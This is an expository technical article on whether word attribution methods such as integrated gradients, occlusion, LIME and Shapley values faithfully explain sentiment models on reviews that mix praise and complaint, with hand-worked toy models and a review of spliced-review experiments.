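# Whether word attribution scores are faithful in sentiment models when a review mixes praise and complaint

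## Word scores, faithfulness and mixed reviews

"The music was loud but the waiters were friendly" is a mixed review because it criticizes one feature of a restaurant, the noise, and praises another, the service. Researchers in sentiment analysis, the branch of language processing that classifies the opinions in a text, usually call such a feature an aspect. Most modern sentiment models are neural networks whose calculations nobody can follow by inspection, so engineers often explain an output by giving each word an attribution score, a number meant to show how much the word contributed. The explanation is faithful to the degree that the scores match what the model relied on.

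Two kinds of model might receive this sentence. An overall-rating model gives the whole text one rating, such as a number of stars or a probability that the review is positive. An aspect model outputs only the sentiment towards one aspect, which is either supplied with the text or fixed when the model is trained. *Knowing What, How and Why* (2019) illustrates the aspect task with a sentence about very friendly waiters and simply average pasta. The correct output is positive for the waiters and negative for the pasta.

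A faithful explanation of the overall rating would normally give *friendly* a positive score and *loud* a negative one, each in proportion to its effect on the output. If the model ignored *loud*, that word should score near zero, even if a human diner would have minded the noise. For the service score, *friendly* should get nearly all the attribution and *loud* none, provided that the model kept the two opinions separate. If *loud* lowered the service score, a faithful explanation has to show that too.

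### How the methods compute a score

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) defines an explanation method as a function that takes a text, a position in it and a target class, and returns a relevance score. In the formulas below, $f_k(x)$ is the model's output for class $k$ on text $x$, and $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, a reference input used to measure each word's contribution. For text, the baseline is often a sequence of all-zero embeddings.

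Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the output with respect to the embedding. The simplest one in this family is gradient times input:

$$\phi_t = e_t \cdot \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial e_t}$$

The score estimates how much word $t$ contributes to the output, assuming the output would keep changing at its present rate as the word's embedding shrank to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use the linear case to explain why the score multiplies the gradient by the input. The gradient is the weight $w_i$, which measures how responsive the output is to a feature, whereas the feature's contribution is $w_i x_i$.

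In a network the present rate can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ produced the entire output. A sentiment probability already close to 1 sits on the same kind of plateau. Their remedy is integrated gradients:

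$$\phi_t = (e_t - e'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial e_t}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual text $x$, then multiplies each word's average by the difference between the word's embedding and its baseline value. The word scores add up to $f_k(x) - f_k(x')$, the change in the model's output for class $k$ between the baseline and the text. This property is called completeness. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that this takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

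Perturbation-based methods need no derivatives. They remove or mask words and watch the output. Occlusion does this for one word at a time:

$$\phi_t = f_k(x) - f_k(x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text with word $t$ replaced by the baseline, so the score is the resulting drop in output. Lyu and colleagues point out that removing single words cannot capture the joint effect of several words.

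LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many random subsets of words, runs the model on each partial text $z$, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_w \sum_z \pi_x(z)\Big(f_k(z) - \sum_t w_t z_t\Big)^2, \qquad \phi_t = w_t$$

A word's score is its weight in the linear model that best approximates the network on partial copies of the review. The variable $z_t$ is 1 if word $t$ is present in a copy and 0 if not. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies close to the original count more, and a cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the network is strongly non-linear even near the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A poor fit on the sampled copies gives some warning of this.

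Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them under the name SHAP:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f_k(S \cup \{t\}) - f_k(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $f_k(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. A word's score is the average change in output when it is added to the words already present, taken over every order of adding the words. These scores also sum to the difference between the full output and the output with no words. Lundberg and Lee show that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values have this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model raises its contribution or leaves it the same. Computing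 the scores exactly requires the output for every subset of words. The nine words about the music and the waiters have 512 subsets, and a review of a hundred words has about $10^{30}$, so in practice software samples them.

### Baseline, class and sign

None of these perturbation scores exists until somebody has decided what an absent word is, and integrated gradients needs the same decision for its starting point. One can delete the word, mask it, zero its embedding, or average over words from other texts. Deleting *loud* leaves "The music was but the waiters were friendly", a string unlike most of what the model saw in training, and the output may move for that reason alone. (Writing *quiet* in its place would reverse the opinion instead of removing it, which is a different measurement.)

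Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. They distinguish filling the gaps with reference values chosen regardless of the remaining words from filling them with values that are likely given those words. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. They also cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

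Some of that disagreement would remain even with a common baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each variable, and they call it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. So a mismatch between two heat maps of the same review does not prove that one of them is wrong, and agreement would be weak evidence that both are right.

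A word's score also applies to only one output class. In a model with only positive and negative classes, raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so gradient, occlusion and Shapley scores change sign when the class changes. This symmetry doesn't hold in a five-star model. *Loud* and *friendly* might both count in favour of three stars, because deleting either would leave a review that is all praise or all complaint. Word scores can also depend on whether the method explains a class's probability or the raw class score from which the network computes it, because the probability also depends on the raw scores of all the other classes. Poerner and colleagues ran the gradient methods both ways and treated the results as separate methods.

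Gradient-based methods also differ in whether they keep the sign of a word's effect. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, one per embedding dimension, which a method has to condense into a single score. The dot product with the embedding gives a signed score, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. The length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm) is never negative and shows only how sensitive the output is to the word. Losing the sign may do little harm in a review that is all praise, but in a mixed review an unsigned heat map can highlight *loud* and *friendly* equally without showing that they affect the prediction in opposite directions.

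### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For example, if a heat map for the service score marks *loud* in red, as evidence against good service, it looks like a mistake because loud music isn't the waiters' fault. But if the model did lower the service score because of *loud*, the heat map is faithful and the model made the mistake. Lyu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a sentiment model whose explanation highlights *the* and *a* instead of *great*. The model may really depend on those function words, or the explanation may be wrong, and readers can't tell which from the highlights alone.

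Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude any human judgement. People who need an explanation don't know how the model works, so they can judge only whether the explanation looks sensible. They regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Here that would be a heat map with only *friendly* in green, when the service score also depended a good deal on the music. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so counterexamples can always be found.

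Word scores can be both faithful and plausible. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, tested six attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models that they had fine-tuned for classification. On film-review sentences, Shapley values were the most faithful, followed by LIME. Each method's top four words overlapped by more than 60% with the top four ranked by GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert, but the correlation with GPT-4 over the full ranking was weak. The sentences averaged only seven to nine words, and the study did not examine mixed ones separately. Lu and Ma also measured faithfulness by replacing words with padding, which may have favored Shapley values and LIME because they compute their scores in a similar way.

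### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Tests by removal are nonetheless the most common ones, and two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, have become standard. Both apply to a rationale $r$, the set of words that an explanation selects as the grounds of a prediction. With $m(x)_j$ for the model's probability of the class $j$ that it predicted on the full text,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

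Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the rationale, so a large value is good. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything except the rationale, so a small value is good, despite the name. To turn continuous scores into a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take the top $k$ words, where $k$ is the average length of the human-annotated rationales in the same dataset. Alternatively, they average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

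Their figures for film reviews show that plausibility and faithfulness do not always go together. The classifier was a BERT model feeding an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence. The area under a precision-recall curve measures agreement with human rationales, and higher is better.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
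|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights, which set how much each position counts in the network, matched the human annotators best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, not counting random scores. LIME matched the annotators barely better than random scores did, but it did best on both removal measures.

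Lyu and colleagues question three assumptions behind such measures. Words may not contribute independently, so removing one can change the effect of the others. A text with missing words may be meaningless to the model, which could itself change the output. A removal test also in effect treats one explanation method, removing words, as the ground truth for judging the others. Mixed reviews make the measures harder to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues call negative comprehensiveness counter-intuitive because the model became more confident after its supposed reasons were removed. Yet if a model that predicts overall ratings classifies the restaurant review as positive, deleting *loud* should raise its confidence. A method that ranks words by absolute score may correctly include *loud* in the rationale because the word mattered, but doing so would lower its comprehensiveness score. Sufficiency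 can also be negative, since the model may rate *friendly* alone as more positive than the whole sentence.

### Why mixed reviews are a hard test

When a review only praises, an attribution method can do well by finding the opinion words. When a review also complains, the method must get each word's direction right too. Contributions can cancel, leaving the output near its baseline value even though two words moved it strongly. A word like *but* can reduce the weight of the text before it and increase the weight of the text after it. That effect can't be assigned to any single word, yet heat maps, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. An aspect model may also base its answer on an opinion about the wrong aspect, and a faithful explanation would then look wrong because it would highlight that opinion.

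## A two-opinion sentence worked by hand

When a model is small enough to write on one line, anyone can see what it relies on and check each attribution score against that. Suppose a model rates "The music was loud but the waiters were friendly" using only two variables. $F$ is 1 if *friendly* is present and 0 if not, and $L$ is defined the same way for *loud*. The baseline is the text with neither word.

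### A complaint that cancels the praise

Let the model start at three stars, add a star for *friendly* only when *loud* is absent, and take a star off for *loud*:

$$s = 3 + F(1-L) - L$$

The output is 3 with neither word, 4 with *friendly* alone, 2 with *loud* alone and 2 with both. *Friendly* therefore adds 1 only when *loud* is absent.

Occlusion starts from the full sentence and its two-star rating. Deleting *friendly* leaves the rating at 2, so *friendly* scores 2 − 2 = 0. Deleting *loud* raises the rating to 4, so *loud* scores 2 − 4 = −2.

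To compute the gradient, we let $F$ and $L$ take any value between 0 and 1. Both equal 1 at the full text, so the slope with respect to $F$, $1-L$, is 0, and the slope with respect to $L$, $-1-F$, is −2. Multiplying each slope by its input of 1 gives the same scores as occlusion.

A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the rating over the two orders in which the words can be added. If *friendly* comes first, it raises the rating from 3 to 4, and *loud* then lowers it from 4 to 2. If *loud* comes first, it lowers the rating from 3 to 2, and *friendly* adds nothing. The score for *friendly* is the average of +1 and 0, which is +0.5, and the score for *loud* is the average of −2 and −1, which is −1.5. The two scores sum to −1, which is the full text's rating of 2 minus the baseline of 3.

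Integrated gradients turns both dials up together. When both stand at $\alpha$, the slopes are $1-\alpha$ and $-1-\alpha$, so

$$\phi_F = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \phi_L = \int_0^1 (-1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = -1.5$$

These match the Shapley values because the two methods coincide for multilinear functions, in which variables may multiply one another but none is squared or passed through a nonlinear function. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) relies on this result.

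LIME fits a constant and two word weights to the four outputs. If all four texts count equally, a word's weight is the average output with the word minus the average without it. That is (4 + 2)/2 − (3 + 2)/2 = 0.5 for *friendly* and (2 + 2)/2 − (3 + 4)/2 = −1.5 for *loud*. The fit is off by a quarter of a star on each text. LIME normally gives more influence to texts close to the original. If a text's influence halves with each missing word, the weights become +0.33 and −1.67. As the influence of the text with neither word approaches zero, the weights approach the occlusion scores, 0 and −2.

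So the methods give different results for whether *friendly* affected the rating, although the arithmetic is correct in each. The praise made no difference here because every text containing *loud* gets two stars, but it would add a star in a review that didn't mention the noise.

### Equal scores from different models

The next model, $s = 3 + 0.5F - 1.5L$, has no veto. The table compares its outputs with those of the veto model and a cancelling model, $s = 3 + F - L$.

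| Model | Neither word | *friendly* only | *loud* only | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Additive | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cancelling | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

In the additive model, every method returns the coefficients, +0.5 and −1.5. Shapley values, integrated gradients and the unweighted LIME fit therefore give the veto and additive models the same scores, and both models give the sentence two stars. But these scores don't determine how an edit would change the rating. Deleting *loud* raises it by 2 stars in the veto model and by 1.5 in the additive one. Deleting *friendly* changes nothing in the veto model but lowers the rating by half a star in the additive one.

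Occlusion separates these two models, but not some others. The model $s = 4 - 2L$ has no term for *friendly* and gives two stars with *loud* and four without it. Its occlusion scores are 0 and −2, the same as the veto model's, even though *friendly* can add a whole star in the veto model. Gradient times input does not separate this pair either.

In the cancelling model, *friendly* scores +1 and *loud* scores −1, so the output stays at 3. A model that used neither word would also output 3, so the word scores can show whether the two opinions offset each other or had no effect, but a neutral rating alone can't. A removal test can also miss the difference. If the rationale contains *friendly* and *loud*, the only words this model uses, deleting both leaves the output at 3. A comprehensiveness score based on the star rating would then be zero, the same as for deleting the irrelevant word *music*.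 The test has to delete the two words separately to show that each opinion moved the rating by a full star.

### A probability near its ceiling

A hypothetical classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive. It adds 6 to a raw score, or logit, for *excellent* and subtracts 1 for *loud*, then converts the total $z$ to a probability with the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A review with both words has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.9933. The probability is 0.9975 with *excellent* alone, 0.2689 with *loud* alone and 0.5 with neither.

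| Score | *excellent* | *loud* |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, on the probability | +0.724 | −0.004 |
| Gradient times input, on the probability | +0.040 | −0.007 |
| Shapley value, on the probability | +0.611 | −0.118 |
| Integrated gradients, on the probability | +0.592 | −0.099 |
| Any of these methods, on the logit | +6 | −1 |

The logistic curve is almost flat where the probability is 0.9933, with a slope of only about 0.0066. Gradient times input multiplies that slope by 6 for *excellent* and by −1 for the other opinion word, so *excellent* scores 0.040, although deleting it would lower the probability by 0.724. Shapley values and integrated gradients no longer agree exactly because the logistic curve isn't multilinear.

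Deleting the complaint, *loud*, changes the probability by about 0.004, which would be invisible on most heat maps. Yet the classifier always subtracts one point from the logit for *loud*, and in a review with no praise that would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.27. A near-zero score in a glowing review is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores complaints. Here, also computing the scores on the logit would reveal the one-point effect.

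### Scores for the service alone

Suppose the complaint about noise also affects an aspect model's service score, so that $s = F - 0.4L$. Every method gives *friendly* +1 and *loud* −0.4. The attribution to *loud* matches its coefficient in the model, so it is faithful even if it looks implausible.

A noun can also receive credit without expressing any opinion. Let $W$ be 1 if *waiters* is present, and let the model be $s = W \times F$, so that *friendly* counts only if *waiters* is there for it to describe. The output is 1 with both words and 0 otherwise. Whichever word comes second in an ordering produces the whole output, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Occlusion gives each word a score of 1, since deleting either brings the output to 0, and the scores then add up to twice the output. It is correct to credit *waiters* in this model because it determines whether *friendly* counts, so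 an aspect noun in a real rationale isn't necessarily an error.

The noun *waiters* can also get half the credit when the model ignores it, simply because it appears alongside *friendly* in the reference texts. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares two ways of filling in absent features. Baseline Shapley uses fixed baseline values, whereas conditional-expectation Shapley averages the model's output over reference texts that share the features still present. Suppose a model has $s = F$, so it ignores *waiters*, and half the reference texts contain both words while half contain neither. The average output is 0.5 when neither word's presence is known, and 1 once either word is known to be present, because the two always appear together. Conditional-expectation Shapley therefore gives *waiters* and *friendly* 0.25 each, whereas baseline Shapley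 gives them 0 and 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model did not use seven of its ten input variables, yet the conditional version gave them non-zero scores, while the baseline version gave them zero. In restaurant reviews, *waiters* and *friendly* could get equal scores because the model needs both words or merely because they often appear together.

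### What the impossibility theorem proves

The veto and additive models are one example of two different models that can have the same scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

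The theorem assumes that features take continuous values and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test, in which someone uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model, for example that the output rises when a feature increases slightly, or that it doesn't. In the worst case over the class of models, the rates of correctly accepting and correctly rejecting the first claim sum to at most 1, so the test is no better than a coin toss.

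A loudness dial $\ell$ shows why. It runs from 0, for no mention of noise, to 1, for *loud*, and the model is $s = 3 + 0.5F + g(\ell)$ with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = -1.5$. Here are three possible shapes for $g$ between those two points:

- It falls steadily, so its slope at 1 is −1.5.
- It falls to −2 at $\ell = 0.5$ and climbs back to −1.5, so its slope at 1 is +1.
- It falls to −1.5 at $\ell = 0.5$ and stays there, so its slope at 1 is zero.

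SHAP and integrated gradients give loudness a score of −1.5 in all three cases, since both depend here only on the difference between $g(1)$ and $g(0)$. But reducing loudness a little raises the rating in the first model, lowers it in the second and has no effect in the third, so you can't tell from the score alone which model produced it. The general proof likewise relies on a rich class containing models with the same scores but opposite behaviour near the input.

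The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP would mislead someone about the sentiment classifiers that engineers train in practice. It also concerns small changes to continuous features, whereas people edit reviews by whole words. An embedding can change continuously, but almost none of the points between two words correspond to anything a customer could write. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion or gradient times input because neither is complete. In the veto model, their scores sum to −2, while the output changes by −1.

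Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is different from what the theorem claims. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but their scores can still leave the model's behaviour undetermined.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes the theorem for stating the unsurprising fact that a linear explanation can't capture a highly non-linear model. It claims that feature scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The loudness example needs only a single bend, so the difficulty doesn't require a highly non-linear model. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. For a mixed review, this could discard the information that matters, since a group containing both *loud* and *friendly* would get a single score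 of 0 in the cancelling model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. If a restaurant owner wants to know whether the rating would rise without the word *loud*, an engineer can delete the word and run the model again. That takes one extra call, while sampled Shapley values may need thousands.

### Which question each score answers

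Defenders of attribution methods can accept all this arithmetic. They reply that each score measures something definite, and that complaints arise when people take it to measure something else. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually an ill-posed question which of two explanations is correct. Hama and colleagues similarly argue that the methods typically define importance differently, and that there is no accepted definition they are all meant to estimate.

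*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) classifies many attribution methods by how much of the words' joint effects they include. A word's pure effect is its effect on the model's output when all other words are absent, and its full effect, which occlusion measures, is its effect when they are all present. The Shapley value lies between them, dividing each joint effect equally among the words involved. The questions and answers for the veto model follow.

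| Score | Question it answers | *friendly* | *loud* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | What does the word add to the baseline text? | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value | What does the word add on average, over every order of adding the words? | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change comes through this word as all the words fade in together? | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| LIME, unweighted | What weight does the word get in the best linear fit to the partial texts? | +0.5 | −1.5 |
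| Occlusion | What does the word add to the rest of the finished text? | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | How much does the word contribute if the output's present rate of change holds all the way to the baseline? | 0 | −2 |

Fumagalli and colleagues turn this into a guide for choosing a method. A user decides whether to explain one prediction or the model as a whole, and whether to score single words, groups or interactions. The other two choices are how to fill in missing features and how much of the joint effects to include.

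The table leaves out some useful information, such as which changes to the input would alter the predicted class. A counterfactual explanation identifies one such change. If three stars or more counts as positive, deleting *loud* changes the veto model's prediction from negative to positive, but deleting *friendly* doesn't. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that a single counterfactual shows which features to modify without ranking them and, unlike SHAP, need not account for the whole output.

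*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones, and argues that this undermines them as a foundation for feature attribution. The paper judges relevance by a selective explanation, which picks out features that settle the prediction, whereas Shapley values give an additive explanation, which divides the output among all features. The veto model shows a mild version of this conflict. *Loud* settles the two-star rating by itself, so *friendly* is irrelevant in the selective sense, yet it has a Shapley value of +0.5. Defenders of Shapley values would be right to say that +0.5 is the correct share for *friendly* under the Shapley definition.

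Their reply still leaves a practical problem, because heat maps are rarely labelled with the question their scores answer. A reader who sees *friendly* in pale green will probably assume that the word raised this rating, but in the veto model it didn't. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the explanation of a model as causal, a matter of which details make a difference to its behaviour. By that standard, a claim about a word has to specify the change that would make the difference. For *loud*, the change could be deleting it from the finished review, adding it to an empty template, or replacing it with *quiet*. None of the scores in the table measures the effect of that replacement, because the formula has no term for *quiet*.

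### Adding a score for the pair

The natural repair is to stop forcing a joint effect into two separate numbers. The interaction between two words is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each alone. With $v$ for the model's output on the words listed, it is

$$I = v(F,L) - v(F) - v(L) + v(\emptyset)$$

In the veto model, the interaction is 2 − 4 − 2 + 3 = −1. An explanation with *friendly* at +1, *loud* at −1 and the pair at −1 reproduces all four outputs. It also correctly predicts that deleting *loud* raises the rating by 2, because the deletion removes both the word's own −1 and the pair's −1. The additive model has an interaction of 0, which distinguishes the two explanations. In the service model $s = W \times F$, each word alone scores 0 and the pair scores +1, so the credit goes to the combination of *waiters* and *friendly*.

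With two words, the interaction $I$ also determines how far a word's Shapley value is from the effect of deleting that word. A word's occlusion score equals its Shapley value plus $I/2$, and its pure effect equals its Shapley value minus $I/2$. For *loud* in the veto model, these are −1.5 − 0.5 = −2 and −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The Shapley values don't limit the size of $I$, so even a whole word's score can have the wrong sign for a particular edit. If $I$ were +4, the same Shapley values of +0.5 and −1.5 would belong to a model in which deleting *loud* lowers the output by 0.5, despite its negative score. The output for *loud* alone would then be −0.5, which is impossible for a star rating but possible for a raw class score.

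Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. The classifier with *excellent* and *loud* adds two numbers, so its interaction on the logit is zero. On the probability, the interaction is 0.9933 − 0.9975 − 0.2689 + 0.5, or about +0.23. It arises only because the logistic curve flattens, so it is not evidence that the classifier linked the complaint to the praise.

Computing interactions between pairs of words is manageable. Each interaction needs four model outputs, although a nine-word sentence has 36 pairs and a hundred-word review has 4,950. If every possible group of words gets a score, the number of scores doubles with each added word, and Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that so many numbers are hard to interpret. In a longer text, the interaction between two words also depends on which other words are present, so the choice between pure, partial and full effects has to be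 made again for pairs.

Fumagalli and colleagues tried pair scores on a real mixed sentence, "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", with a language model fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model gave the sentence about 0.81 and the baseline about 0.54. The word *but* had a negative effect by itself, yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both *bad* and *enjoyable*. They find this intuitive, since "bad, but" suggests a reversal. This is only one sentence, and an output confined to a fixed range can produce some interaction just by flattening near its limits. Still, in this trained model the score for *but* changes sign with the amount of context included, which a single heat map would not show.

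## Spliced reviews and phrases that contradict their surroundings

Researchers have tested trained networks' word scores on texts where they have independent reason to expect praise in one place and complaint in another. They compare the scores with that expectation because there is no simple formula to check them against. The main experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and used recurrent and convolutional networks and a few early transformers, all much smaller than current language models.

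### Ten sentences from different reviews

Poerner and colleagues made mixed texts by splicing Yelp reviews from Pennsylvania. They labelled one- and two-star reviews negative and four- and five-star reviews positive, and discarded the three-star ones. After training networks on whole reviews, they split the test reviews into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. One spliced text, which one of their networks classified as positive, contains "Service was excellent and food very good", "This was a disaster", a complaint about wasting 25 dollars, and "Friendly staff".

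Every word keeps the label of the review it came from. An explanation counts as a hit if its top-scoring word for the predicted class comes from a review with that label:

$$\text{hit}(\phi, X) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,y(X, t^*) = f(X)\,\big], \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t \phi(t, f(X), X)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the class the network assigns to splice $X$, $y(X,t)$ is the label of the review that supplied word $t$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the positive splice above, *excellent* would be a hit if its sentence came from a positive review, and *disaster* would be a miss if its sentence came from a negative one. A method's accuracy is its share of hits over about 7,550 splices. The procedure needs no human annotators. Unlike a deletion test, it leaves every sentence grammatical, although the text as a whole makes no sense.

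Two of the five networks, a GRU and an LSTM, process words in sequence, here in both directions. A third, a CNN, computes features from five-word windows and keeps each feature's highest value. The other two, a QGRU and a QLSTM, combine such windows with a simpler sequential step. All five classified between 95.4% and 96.5% of ordinary test reviews correctly.

Besides gradients and occlusion, Poerner and colleagues tested two methods that work backwards from the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the text's score and a baseline's score. They also introduced LIMSSE, a version of LIME for networks sensitive to word order. LIME removes words at random, so the remaining words often lose their original neighbors.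 LIMSSE draws 3,000 substrings of one to six consecutive words and fits a linear model to the network's outputs for them.

The table gives the Yelp accuracies. Gradient scores here explain the probability of the predicted class, and the other methods explain its raw score.

| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
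| Gradient times input | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

A random word does well because about two thirds of the words in an average splice came from reviews with the predicted label. An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore barely better than choosing a word at random. The gradient norm stays close to that level on four networks, and on the GRU its top word came from a review with the predicted label less often than a random word would have.

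Single-word occlusion also did worse than chance on the CNN. Poerner and colleagues point to earlier work showing that perturbation methods can be insensitive when there are more relevant words than the removed window covers. A splice with *excellent*, *very good* and *friendly* contains several positive words, so removing one may hardly change the output. This is especially likely in a CNN that keeps only the highest value of each feature, because the next-highest value is used instead. Removing seven words at a time, and scoring each word by the average change over the stretches that contain it, raised the accuracy for every network.

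Gradient times input was also more accurate on the CNN when it explained the probability (0.95) than when it explained the raw score (0.86). A two-class network can respond to praise by raising the positive score or by lowering the negative one, and an explanation of the positive score alone misses the latter. Poerner and colleagues suspect that this omission also reduced the accuracy of LRP and DeepLIFT on the QGRU, QLSTM and CNN.

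### Why a gradient's length can't tell praise from complaint

The failure of the gradient norm is easiest to see in a model that sums the word embeddings and takes the dot product of the sum with a weight vector $w$. The gradient with respect to every word's embedding is then $w$, so *excellent*, *disaster* and *the* all get the same score, the length of $w$, even though they affect the model's output very differently. The dot product $e_t \cdot w$ also depends on the word's own embedding $e_t$, so it can differ between words and be positive or negative.

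In a deeper network the gradients differ from word to word, but the length still contains no information about direction. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{neg}}}{\partial e_t} = -\frac{\partial p_{\text{pos}}}{\partial e_t} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \left\| \frac{\partial p_{\text{neg}}}{\partial e_t} \right\| = \left\| \frac{\partial p_{\text{pos}}}{\partial e_t} \right\|$$

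Each word has the same norm for both classes, so if *disaster* ranks first in the explanation of a negative prediction, it also ranks first in the explanation of a positive one. With the dot product, the ranking for one class is the reverse of the ranking for the other.

Poerner and colleagues ran the same test on newsgroup posts with 20 topics. There the norm did much better relative to chance on the CNN, with an accuracy of 0.70 against 0.21 for a random word. It can evidently locate influential words in some networks, probably because the words that most affect a topic's score usually raise it. On the recurrent networks, it was still far behind the signed methods.

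### When the right fragment is the wrong answer

Poerner and colleagues base the splicing test on the stated assumption that, on average, the most relevant words for a class lie in fragments from reviews with that label. They note that this does not always hold, because a positive review may contain complaints and will almost certainly contain neutral sentences.

In one splice that the LSTM classified as negative, the fragments from negative reviews include a sentence by someone who luckily eats salmon. If *luckily* were the top word for the negative class, it would count as a hit, even though the word is positive. The test could also penalize a faithful method. Suppose a splice includes a sentence from a two-star review about the good size of the room, and the network classifies the splice as positive mainly because of *good*. A faithful explanation would rank *good* first, which would count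 as a miss. Even a perfectly faithful method would therefore score below 1.00, by an unknown amount.

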